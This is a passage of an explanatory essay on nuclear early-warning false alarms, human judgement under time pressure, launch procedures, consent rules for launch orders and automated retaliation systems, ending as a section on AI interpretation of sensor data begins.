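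Petrov told his superiors about the alarm and, by NTI's account, flagged it as false. He told the BBC many years later that he was reprimanded for mistakes in that night's logbook, not for his decision. The Soviet military may also have wanted a reason to blame him instead of the satellites.

It is probably fairest to say that Petrov departed from his reporting orders but did the job a duty officer was there to do. If nobody at Serpukhov-15 had any discretion, the computer could have sent its warnings straight to Moscow. A more cautious option was to pass the warning up and say that he doubted it. Whether that would have been safer depends on whether his superiors would have passed on the doubt along with the warning. A commander who heard "five missiles, probably false" might have reported only "five missiles" to the next person.

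### Did a human save the world?

Petrov removed a real danger by reporting a false alarm, but nobody knows how large that danger was. Many accounts say he prevented a nuclear war. That is true only if, had he reported an attack, everyone above him would have believed it and someone would have ordered a launch before the radars could show that nothing was coming. This might have happened, three weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, but it was far from certain. In 1995 a false warning reached Boris Yeltsin himself, and no launch followed.

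Even if Petrov did prevent a war, one correct decision is very little evidence of how often human judgement succeeds. An officer who was right only half the time would have had an even chance of being right that night. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at the screen would also have been right, then and throughout the nuclear age, because every recorded warning of a nuclear attack has been false. We have to look at an officer's reasons to tell good judgement from a habit of disbelief, and Petrov said that his decision was partly a guess.

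The same reasoning could have led Petrov to dismiss a real attack. Five missiles might have been an accidental or unauthorised launch, or a small strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership before it could respond. They might have been the first five of several hundred, since a satellite can detect only missiles that have already launched. Petrov stuck to his view as the count rose from one to five, and it would be useful to know what count would have changed his mind.

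Disbelief was still the right default, because the evidence was weak and a mistake could have led to nuclear war. But an early-warning system should not depend on its duty officer guessing correctly, since another officer might have worse instincts than Petrov's. According to Encyc, engineers later dealt with the fault by comparing the satellites' reports with those of another satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator. Because that satellite looked from a different angle, it would not normally receive the same mirror-like reflection.

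### The airliner that seemed to dive

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and destroyed it, killing all 290 people on board.

The cruiser's Aegis system, a network of radars and computers, recorded the data it received. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the tapes showed that the plane held a nearly constant course, climbed steadily and kept transmitting a civilian identification code. Data from another American ship, the USS *Sides*, agreed. Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the crew nevertheless concluded the plane was flying at the speed of a fighter and descending, perhaps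 to attack. Captain Will Rogers believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, mostly blamed human error. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings that sailors under the pressure of combat misread the radar data and passed false information to the captain. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), one operator had reported a brief military identification signal, and some of the crew became convinced that they were tracking an F-14. The investigators thought that at least one of these crew members then unconsciously distorted the data to fit their expectations, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment".

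Another possible explanation for the reports that Flight 655 was descending is that the crew confused its Aegis track number with that of another aircraft. *The Vincennes incident* examines this possibility, and Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* gives a detailed version. In that version, the computer switched the airliner from number 4474 to 4131, the number the *Sides* was using, and gave 4474 to an American navy jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the navy jet.

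If this version is right, Rogers's error was more understandable, because he asked a sensible question and got an accurate answer about the wrong plane. It doesn't clear the whole crew, because the airliner's altitude was available on the ship throughout, and anyone who watched it briefly could have noticed that the plane was climbing. The two explanations are also compatible, since people who already expected a diving fighter would have had little reason to question a report of one.

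An attack from the air was much more plausible during a gun battle than on a quiet morning, so the crew could reasonably demand less evidence before treating an aircraft as hostile. But it was unreasonable to count the fighting twice by also letting it lead them to mistake a climb for a descent.

The comparison with a nuclear decision is imperfect because Rogers was defending a ship that a single aircraft might have sunk, and waiting too long could have killed his crew. A president with submarines at sea can wait longer. Still, Rogers had about as many minutes as an American president would have in Blair's timetable, and better evidence at hand. Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci as saying that the record of the combat gave a "sense of inexorability". Data that should have interrupted the sequence were available, but nobody used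 them in time.

### Putting people in the president's chair

No president has faced a convincing warning of a mass attack with only minutes to decide, so researchers have tried to simulate that situation. The most realistic attempt is *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality experience by the political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt. The "biscuit" is the card with the president's identification codes.

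*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a virtual reality simulation in which the participant plays the American president. An alarm sounds, staff hurry the president to a secure room, and a clock starts counting down from 15 minutes. A voice from Strategic Command presses for a decision before the time runs out. The participant is given three strike options and has to decide whether to fire back before the incoming missiles destroy the American ones in their silos. The simulation ends when a military aide shows the codes needed to give the order, so participants never learn what their choice would have led to.

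Weiner and Kütt ran the study in autumn 2021 with two groups, students at Princeton University and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. An abstract for a seminar at the program describes one experiment and two "controlled observations". The researchers recorded what participants did in the headset and interviewed them afterwards. They deposited the transcripts in a public research archive as *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025).

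Most participants launched, but accounts differ on how many. Kütt told a journalist in December 2021 that the great majority so far had picked one of the three strikes and that "only very few decided not to respond" (reposted by the International Society for Presence Research as *’15 minutes to save the world’*). In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a later podcast interview with Weiner, Riles puts the figure at two-thirds, even though participants had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be false. A third holding back is more than "very few", but Kütt was speaking while the project was still under way, so the final proportion who launched may have been lower. Two-thirds seems the safer figure to use, with some caution.

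Weiner said that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and that some seemed to choose a strike partly to make the pressure stop. In the podcast, she also said that people fell back on familiar strategic language and tried to protect the missiles more than they thought about the people who would die.

It is unclear how much this reveals about a real president. The participants knew that nobody would die. They were students and policy staff who had not spent years responsible for nuclear weapons, although a new president may not have had much practice either. People's behaviour in virtual reality also does not always match their behaviour in real emergencies. *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms*, a study of how pedestrians respond to danger, describes earlier research on hotel evacuations in which people's choices in a virtual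 fire matched those in a physical exercise in some scenarios but not in others.

The result is also limited as evidence of how people treat false alarms, because someone who joins a virtual-reality simulation of a nuclear crisis has good reason to expect an attack in it. A warning that would normally be hard to believe is quite believable there. The proportion who launched therefore measures what people do when they think an attack is likely, more than whether they can recognise a false warning. To measure that ability, researchers would need to give some participants a true warning and others a false one, vary the evidence, and count how often participants believed false warnings or dismissed true ones.

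The project also has a political purpose. The designers worked with Blair's campaign group, Global Zero, which helped fund it. When the simulation debuted at the Munich Security Conference, Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* presented it as a credible experience of deciding under "U.S. nuclear warfighting strategy". A scenario built to show that a decision is nearly impossible is likely to leave out things that might make it easier, such as a calm adviser who suggests waiting, though the political purpose doesn't make the results false.

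### What was on the menu

Part of the readiness to launch may come from how advisers present the choices. Weiner later ran a survey experiment in which some people saw a list of strikes and others saw the same list with "don't launch" added. More people declined to launch when the list included that option. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that those who switched had come from the group choosing the strike with the fewest deaths. They seem to have wanted to minimise harm, but to have forgotten, or never realised, that they could refuse every strike. Weiner argues that a president's briefing should always present not launching as prominently as the strikes.

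A larger experiment found that adding a worse option can make a nuclear strike more attractive. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, asked 2,957 American adults to imagine a war with Iran that the United States was going to win, but in which it would lose soldiers. They could continue the ground war or end it with a nuclear strike. One group considered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other considered one that would kill 2 million. Later, everyone chose among the ground war and both strikes. The smaller strike gained support when the larger one was also an option, including from people who had earlier rejected nuclear weapons.

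The experiment also varied how many American soldiers the strike would save. Support was lower for a strike that cut expected deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than for one that cut them from 8,000 to zero, though each would save 8,000. The appeal of eliminating a loss entirely could also affect how a president responds to a missile warning, because a president told that silos will be destroyed in a few minutes may want to save them all.

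These participants were deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first, with no warning to interpret and no time limit, so the percentages do not apply to a president facing an alarm. But their choices changed with the list of options they were shown, even when the facts stayed the same, and that effect probably does apply. The way the STRATCOM commander presents the strikes could therefore affect which one a president picks.

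In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players in which both sides' nuclear command systems might be vulnerable to cyberattack. Players who feared that their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to fire first. The bigger danger came from players who were overconfident that they could disable the other side's weapons. So doubt about one's own equipment need not cause panic, at least among players with time to discuss it.

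It would be unwise to put too much weight on any of these studies. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found 256 suitable articles published since the end of the Cold War and concluded that the field still consisted largely of scattered, one-off studies. Much of it is about what the public thinks of nuclear weapons, which is only loosely related to how a leader would interpret a warning.

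### Time, rank and expectation

Acute stress narrows attention and time pressure makes people rely more on rules of thumb, according to *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). In its mathematical model, errors of perception and reasoning increase with stress, bias and fear of loss, and decrease as people get more time. The direction of these effects is plausible, but the model does not predict how many mistakes a particular president would make in seven minutes.

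A rule of thumb can also be right, as Petrov's was when he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. But someone in a hurry is unlikely to ask where the rule came from or when it would fail. Narrow attention makes this worse, because a person staring at the most alarming display may not check the one that contradicts it.

Adding people to the conversation helps only if they feel able to disagree. The neuroscientist Moran Cerf has argued that speaking order matters because, if the president gives an opinion first, the others on the call, who all rank lower, are less likely to contradict it (Deccan Herald's *Nuclear war could end the world* describes the proposal). Having the president speak last would take almost no effort, but it would not help much if the advisers had already heard "high confidence" from the same commander and had no information of their own.

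Some reformers would go further and require a second person's consent. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, examines the case for leaving the decision to one leader, chiefly that one person can act fast and that an enemy cannot block retaliation by killing a second decision-maker. Wellerstein is not convinced that these benefits always outweigh the risk of one person deciding badly, and notes that requiring two civilians to agree would preserve civilian control. In a false alarm, the value of a second vote depends on what the second person knows. Two officials who see the same corrupted summary may well make the same mistake, though the second might ask which sensors it came from.

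Expectations do the most damage when everyone on the call shares them, because then nobody thinks to question them. The European Leadership Network (2026) points to the Cuban Missile Crisis as a case in which rigid assumptions and misperception brought two nuclear powers close to catastrophe. Leaders need expectations to put a warning in context, but they can state them early so that others know what their reading of the evidence depends on. If Petrov had told a colleague, "I don't believe this because it's only five missiles", the colleague could have asked whether a first strike could be small.

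### When judgement is likely to help

The recorded cases suggest that judgement is useful when a person has time to check the sensor data, an independent source to check it against, and enough freedom to act on any doubts. The cases differ most in the last two conditions.

| Case | Independent evidence | Freedom to doubt | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Working satellites and radars, available at once | Staff could override the computers | Rejected the false attack within minutes |
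| Petrov, 1983 | None before the decision | Limited, because orders were to pass warnings on | Rejected the false attack, partly on a guess |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | The ship's own altitude data and those of the *Sides* | The captain could have held fire, but the crew had become convinced | Shot down an airliner |
| Norway, 1995 | An announcement that had not reached the radar crew | The crew could pass the warning up | Sent the warning up to Yeltsin; no launch followed |

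Time was useful only when it allowed better evidence to arrive. In 1979, the officers had that evidence almost at once. Another two minutes would have helped Petrov little, because his radars could not yet have detected a missile. On the *Vincennes*, watching the altitude for a few more seconds might have been enough. So how much time a leader has matters less than whether a reading that could settle the matter arrives in time.

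Judgement needs independent evidence more than any other condition. Without it, a person can only ask whether the warning is plausible, and the answer will depend on what they already believed. This led to the right conclusion in the 1983 false alarm, but it would have led to the wrong one if the Americans had really launched five missiles.

Freedom to doubt an alarm requires more than the formal authority that Rogers had and every American president has. Someone has to say clearly that not launching is an option, and subordinates need to know that they can report "I think this is false" without ruining their careers. Anyone who doubts an alarm must also give reasons. Otherwise the freedom protects an officer who has stopped believing alarms as much as one who has noticed something wrong.

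An American president ten minutes into a warning would only partly meet these conditions. Radar evidence might arrive in the next few minutes, so the president would do better to ask the commander when it is due, and what it would show if the satellites were wrong, than to choose among strikes. If the commander says no further evidence will arrive before the deadline, the president is in much the same position as Petrov, but with far more at stake in the guess.

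## What fixed procedures add and where they fail

Petrov guessed correctly, but nobody can choose which officer will be on duty for the next false alarm. A good procedure works whoever is on shift. It sets in advance who checks what, who decides, and what action follows a given warning. The people who write it can spend months on a question that a duty officer would have to settle in two minutes.

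Fixed procedures make crews compare one sensor with another even when the first reading looks convincing, and they give a frightened person something definite to do next. They let staff at each command post predict what the others will do. They also stop the people who handle the weapons from using them without an order. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes two safeguards against such unauthorised use. Under the two-person rule, nobody except the president may have sole access to the weapons or sole control of them. Electromechanical locks keep the weapons from working until crews receive a code from a high-level command centre. The bombers got these locks in 1970, the silo-based missiles in 1977 and the submarines only in 1997.

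US doctrine is mostly concerned with whether an order gets through, and a launch order based on a false alarm could meet all five of its core requirements for nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists them: command must be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring.

### The false alerts of 3 and 6 June 1980

NORAD used to send messages constantly to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In June 1980, an integrated circuit failed in the multiplexer, which assembled the messages, and began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. The computer that analysed the sensor data was not the source of the fault. Hart and Goldwater explain that the circuit replaced zeros at random, so different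 posts received different false numbers in different parts of the message.

At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared, NORAD reported that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.

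Soon the same display showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon centre's display showed submarine-launched ones. The Pentagon duty officer called a missile display conference. Within minutes of the first warning, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different things. All the false numbers had come over the circuits from NORAD, not over the direct lines from the sensors.

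The duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, which was supposed to end the incident. Under the rules for such a conference, the Pacific Command's flying command post prepared for takeoff. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat, but the aircraft took off anyway because the steps triggered by the conference were still under way.

Three days later, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and find the faulty part. The error recurred at 3:38 p.m., and land-based missiles appeared on the displays at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. The data were almost identical to those of 3 June, according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written the same day. This time the staff, who seem to have learned from the earlier alarm, settled the matter without a threat assessment conference.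 But the duty officer's instructions were still to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, so bomber crews started their engines again.

The type of fault is further evidence that the telephone call to Brzezinski came in June 1980. Blair, who discussed the call with Brzezinski in 2009, dates it to 1979 but blames a defective computer chip, which was the fault in June 1980. He gives the numbers as 220 and then 2,200 missiles, and a fault that turned zeros into 2s could have produced both.

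### What the repairs could and could not catch

NORAD and the Strategic Air Command made four main changes after the June alerts:

- The routine message now reported only the state of the line and had no spaces for missile numbers. If NORAD's equipment sent a message that did contain missile numbers, an alert would go off at NORAD.
- NORAD's staff got a display of what they were sending to the other posts. Until then they had no way to see it, which is why they could not explain the numbers when the Strategic Air Command telephoned.
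- New software traced each message through the equipment to make sure that what went out matched what had gone in.
- The Strategic Air Command's duty officer would no longer alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, the officer would first compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors.

The new message format is probably the best of these changes, because it prevents the error instead of relying on someone to notice it. But the first three changes only help ensure that NORAD's messages match the data in its computers. They would not have stopped the false alarm of November 1979, when the computers contained a simulated attack and the equipment transmitted it correctly. The comparison with direct sensor data would have exposed both errors, because neither fault affected that data.

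The comparison takes time, though, and a bomber that is slow to leave the ground may not survive a real attack. The old rule was a reasonable way to protect the bombers from missiles that might arrive within minutes. The new rule adds a small delay but reduces false starts. How worthwhile that is depends on how often each kind of alarm occurs.

### Checklists and discretion

The confusion at the command posts in June, after the crews had rejected the false data, led Hart and Goldwater to ask how much a crew should rely on checklists.

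They thought checklists would be very useful in a real attack, because people under great pressure need procedures thought through in advance. But they doubted that anyone could write one for every possible situation. They asked, but did not answer, whether training gave controllers a balance between "reliance on checklist and application of sound judgment". They expected more false alerts, and wrote that the country would have to rely on the crews' collective judgement to recognise them.

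Simple arithmetic supports their doubt about checklists. Suppose a crew has six groups of sensors, and each may show an attack, show nothing or be out of order. That gives 3⁶, or 729, combinations, even before considering the number of missiles or what is happening in the world. A general rule, such as comparing the direct data first, can cover many of these combinations, but someone still has to work out what the comparison means if half the sensors are down.

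A sensible checklist would make the quick, known steps compulsory: comparing the listed displays, checking which sensors are working, calling the listed contacts, and finding out whether anyone has announced a launch or a test. People forget these steps under stress, and there is rarely a good reason to skip them. Crews would have more discretion in interpreting the readings and deciding whether to raise the alarm further. The Pentagon officer on the night of the Mount Hebo alarm used this kind of discretion by not widening the call, although the rules technically required it.

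Playing down a warning does harm if the warning is true, so an officer allowed to do this should have to explain why and keep checking. Letting a crew skip a check to send an alarming report sooner is much harder to justify. The main exception is when a missile is so close that people need to take cover immediately.

Well-rehearsed procedures can also push people towards a launch. Blair argues that checklists drive the reactions to an apparent attack from the bottom of the chain of command to the top, and that everyone involved expects the president to authorise retaliation at once. General Lee Butler, who once led the US strategic forces, said that in practice this drove the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair calls this "jamming" the president. In some high-threat situations, the STRATCOM commander's briefing may last only 30 seconds, and the president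 may then face pressure to decide in six minutes or less.

No rule requires a launch, and no president has ever ordered one in response to a warning, so "invariably" is too strong. The worry is still serious. Procedure can prevent panic by telling people what to do next, but if that is always to choose a strike, a calm president may move towards a launch as steadily as a panicking one.

### Strategic Command's rules for warning crews

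The most detailed American warning rules available to the public are in SI 534-16, a 111-page instruction that STRATCOM issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a partly censored copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), a study by the institute's director, cautions that newer rules may have replaced the instruction.

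The instruction divides warning into three roles. *Detection* means distinguishing a missile launch or a nuclear explosion from known satellites and from background noise, such as the aurora or the sun's glare. *Discrimination* means determining whether the event threatens the United States or its interests. *Notification* means telling the command centres who launched what, when and where. The cases of 1979 and 1980 include an error in each role. At Mount Hebo, the radar reported a rocket body as a missile, a failure of detection. In March 1980, early predictions for a Soviet missile test made it look like a threat to North America, a failure of discrimination. The faulty circuit in June caused a failure of notification only.

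According to the instruction, staff can adjust how many false reports each role produces, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". The instruction also requires strategic warning, which supports decisions by the president and other national leaders, to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. Hayes finds the repeated demand for unambiguous information "often misleading if not delusional", since real information is usually degraded in some way. That seems a little harsh, because crews can reasonably aim for this standard. The demand becomes dangerous if the people who receive a warning assume that the crews have met it.

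The rules are quite different for theatre warning, which covers shorter-range missiles fired at American forces or allies within a region. Because these missiles arrive so soon, commanders chose what the instruction calls "assured" warning, in which crews report as fast as possible and accept a higher chance that the report is false. The reasoning behind the launch threshold supports this choice, because a false report that sends soldiers to a shelter does little harm.

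The crews of the theatre system also have rules for correcting their own mistakes:

| Error | What it means | What the crew must do |
|---|---|---|
| False report | The crew reported an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release | Send a cancellation message immediately, then announce it on a conference call |
| Double release | The crew reported one missile under two track numbers | Cancel one report immediately, then confirm the valid missile on the call |
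| Mistyping | The crew put the missile in the wrong class | Correct the report, reopen the call and explain the cause in the daily report |
| Mission failure | An operator did not report an event that met the criteria | Nothing specific, but the label is the most serious of the four |

If faulty equipment is causing the errors, the crew may shut down its own transmissions until someone has fixed the problem. This power is valuable because it lets the crew stop false data without first convincing everyone who receives it. Cancelling a false report is less reliable, because the cancellation helps only if it arrives before anyone has acted on the report and the recipients believe it.

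An operator who is unsure has good reason to report a missile, because missing one counts as mission failure and a false report can be cancelled. This looser standard suits theatre warning, but a report made under it could affect a strategic decision. The two systems are formally separate but use the same satellites and some of the same ground stations, and a crew's classification of a missile triggers particular actions at higher levels. Hayes fears that a regional event could escalate within minutes through a warning system that is now centralised and global. The separation would be hardest to maintain if a nuclear-armed country fired short-range missiles in a regional war.

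Another rule guards against accidental reports. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, before a missile report goes out. The same operator takes both actions, so this differs from the two-person rule. It guards against an accidental press, but not against an operator who believes a false reading and presses twice. The site commander may drop the requirement in a crisis, which presumably saves a second or so but removes the safeguard when other people are most likely to believe a mistaken report.

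Colour codes can also hide uncertainty. Under the instruction, a type of sensor is "green" if it covers at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come, so up to a quarter may be uncovered. Someone who has heard only the word "green" and doesn't know the threshold may treat an empty display as proof that nothing is coming.

### Genuine orders and sound orders

The most elaborate procedures in a nuclear launch concern whether the order is genuine. Blair describes how the Pentagon centre checks the president's identity and then sends out an order shorter than a typical social media post. The order names the war plan and the starting time, and includes a code that unlocks the weapons and another that must match codes in the launch crews' safe. If the codes match, the crews assume that the order came from the president. A submarine crew that received an order without any earlier rise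 in alert would surface to confirm that it was valid. That rule at least responds to the order being surprising, but the crew would still be confirming only that the order is real.

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, distinguishes "integrity of command", whether an order is genuine, from "soundness of command", whether it is a good order. The paper is mainly about future forces of autonomous weapons, but the distinction comes from how nuclear states have tried to control their arsenals. Integrity depends on codes and secure equipment, and soundness on requiring more than one person to commit the force or on letting people further down the chain of command refuse orders on narrow grounds, such as illegality.

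A launch in response to a false alarm could pass every check of integrity. Suppose that a simulated attack gets into the warning computers, as in November 1979, but that this time it also corrupts the data coming directly from the sensors. The following could then happen without anyone breaking a rule:

1. The equipment confirms that the message arrived exactly as NORAD sent it.
2. The duty officers compare the two displays, as they should, and find that they agree.
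3. The assessment conference reports high confidence in the warning.
4. The STRATCOM commander briefs the president accurately on that assessment.
5. The president chooses a strike and gives the right code.
6. The Pentagon centre sends the order, and the crews match the codes and launch.

Most of these checks correctly confirm that the message is intact, the displays agree, the caller is the president and the codes match. None of this shows that a missile is in the air, but people near the end of the chain may take the successful checks as a sign that somebody earlier has dealt with that question.

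Checking whether a launch order is legal would not help much either. Blair notes that military lawyers have already approved the war plans for use in certain circumstances. An officer who believes that hundreds of warheads are on their way will probably think retaliation lawful. Even a senior officer who doubted that the order was lawful might be too late to stop it, because it normally goes straight from the Pentagon to the launch crews. Blair thinks that a cancellation from STRATCOM would almost certainly arrive after the launch.

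American procedure therefore tests thoroughly whether an order is genuine but hardly tests whether it is sound. Torges plausibly suggests that leaders like the first kind of check because it protects their own control, and resist the second, which usually needs their consent, because it limits what they can do. If this is right, a rule that tests the warning might be easier to introduce than one that lets somebody veto the president. A leader loses no authority by hearing that the radars show nothing, and has as much reason as anyone to avoid being deceived.

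### Adding a second decision-maker

Most proposals to change the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike are aimed at a president who wants to start a nuclear war. A bill introduced in 2017 by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would bar the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorised the strike. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the defense secretary to confirm that an order for first use came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Blair sees some value in both proposals but worries that Congress might be too slow if an enemy was about to attack.

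The exception for retaliation weakens these proposals against false alarms. The bill leaves the president free to respond to a confirmed nuclear attack. During a convincing false alarm, everybody would think the exception applied, and nobody would know until afterwards that the launch was a first use of nuclear weapons. The bill would help only if "confirmed" meant more than high confidence in the sensor reports.

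Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, proposed a rule that does cover retaliation. The president's order would need the consent of two other people, usually the vice president and the speaker of the House, who are next in the line of succession. If nobody could reach them within a reasonable time, the president could decide alone.

Wellerstein compares this with arrangements in other countries, most of which outsiders know only roughly. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each carry a briefcase for authorising a launch, and at least two of them are thought to be needed. Outsiders don't know whether the president must be one of the two. In Israel, the prime minister and the defence minister may both have to consent, with another minister stepping in if one person holds both jobs. China formally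 requires the consent of the heads of two committees, but the same man leads both, so the rule doesn't require a second person to agree.

The main objection to adding people to the launch decision is that it would take too long. Advisers have often joined the president's emergency call too late, and according to Blair, sometimes none of them joined at all. Others fear that an enemy might kill the second decision-maker. Wellerstein answers both objections by letting one person decide alone in circumstances fixed in advance, as Gronlund and colleagues suggest. But the others are most likely to be out of reach during a false alarm that seems to leave only a few minutes.

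The numbers in this rough example are invented. Suppose a president would launch in 20% of convincing false alarms and 90% of real attacks, and a second official would judge independently and be right equally often. Suppose also that in 30% of cases nobody can reach the second official in time.

| Arrangement | Launch in a false alarm | Launch before the deadline in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| President alone | 20% | 90% |
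| Second official must agree and is always reachable | 4% | 81% |
| Second official must agree; president decides alone if the official is out of reach | 9% | 84% |
| Second official must agree; no launch if the official is out of reach | 3% | 57% |

The last arrangement is the safest in a false alarm and looks the worst in a real attack. But missing the deadline does not rule out retaliation, since submarines could still respond later. Someone who thinks silo-based missiles add little will prefer the last arrangement, while someone who thinks deterrence depends on them may prefer the first.

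The example assumes that the two people judge independently, which is too optimistic. If the second official hears the same summary and agrees with a mistaken president 80% of the time, the chance of a launch in a false alarm falls only from 20% to 16%, even if the official is always reachable. If the president can decide alone when the official is unreachable, the chance is about 17%. Wellerstein raises a similar concern about group size, because small groups are prone to groupthink and in larger ones nobody may feel responsible for the decision.

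It would probably be better for the second person to check the warning than to vote on the strike. This person could examine the original sensor readings from the first minute, ask what might have made them wrong, and report directly to the president. Others could prepare the briefing at the same time, so the check need not delay the decision. This fits Hart and Goldwater's advice to separate deciding whether an attack is under way from managing the response. The check would still fail if every available reading was false.

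Relying on officers to refuse a plainly mad launch order leaves everyone unsure who can veto an order and when. It is also particularly unlikely to work in a false alarm, because an order to retaliate would not look mad to people who believed the warning. Some people think this informal veto makes formal change unnecessary, but Wellerstein asks why, in that case, the government doesn't make the veto official.

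### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union went further than the United States in handing retaliation to rules. During the Cold War it built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to ensure it could strike back even if an American attack killed its leaders. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains how it worked. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership still worked. If none did, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. Some form of the system may still be active.

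On this description, Perimeter was less vulnerable to false warnings than a policy of launching on warning, though it is often compared to a doomsday machine. It needed an actual explosion, so sunlight on a cloud could not have set it off, and it left the last step to a person. A leader who trusted it would have had less reason to launch on doubtful evidence, because retaliation no longer depended on the leader surviving.

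Its weak point was the assumption that a lost communications link meant the leaders were dead. A single nuclear explosion, perhaps an accident, might destroy the link while the leaders were alive elsewhere. The signs of an explosion and the loss of contact would then have the same cause, so together they would be much weaker evidence of a successful attack on the leadership than they seemed. The official in the bunker would have had the authority to launch but perhaps very little information for checking the system's output.

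In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz mention two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want the United States to build its own dead hand to deter an attack on Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz are more concerned that a country might use automation to get its way in a crisis. A nuclear-armed opponent may not believe a threat that would be suicidal to carry out. A computer programmed to carry out the threat would do so regardless of the consequences, unless it was also programmed to take them into account. Handing over the decision can therefore make the threat more believable, just as a driver in a game of chicken can show that he won't swerve by throwing his steering wheel out of the window.

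They tested this on British respondents with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO sends missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, a computer will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

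- **800 members of the public, 2023.** Respondents put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat about 12 percentage points higher when it was automated. The share strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9% to 20%.
- **About 1,060 members of the public, 2024.** The researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.
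- **117 members of Parliament, 2024.** Support for defying Putin was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated. But the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, so they did not find the automated threat more credible.

These results are mixed, and the MPs' answers are the hardest to explain. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. The study measures what people say about a story in which intelligence agencies have confirmed that the system is switched on. A real government would have to decide whether the system was really on, and a leader could easily lie about it.

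The public's answers also pose a problem for the theory. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points, even if NATO did not defy Putin. A threat gives people a reason to comply only if complying is safer than defying it. On average, automation raised the perceived risk of both choices by about the same amount, so defiance looked no riskier relative to compliance than it had before. Respondents may have backed down because the whole situation frightened them more.

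Their fear of accidents was reasonable. The system in the story launches on a report from the early-warning system, so a false alarm would be enough to start a nuclear war. Perimeter, by contrast, waits for an explosion and hands the decision to an official. The story's threat is supposed to be credible because nobody could stop the launch, but this also means that nobody could reject a false report.

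Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such a system, and a leader might well not want one. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that authoritarian rulers are especially reluctant to hand important decisions to anyone or anything else. It also warns that opponents might influence an automated system by manipulating its data. Under a launch rule like the one in the story, an opponent or third country able to fake a NATO missile launch on Russia's sensors could cause Russia's weapons to fire.

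## When AI interprets the sensor data

Governments are more interested in using AI to interpret satellite and radar data than in letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone proposes. Computers already do much of this interpretation, but most new proposals involve machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in a large set of examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) points out that such a program stores what it has learned as a vast number of internal values, so people generally cannot tell how it reached a particular result.

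### What exists and what is only proposed

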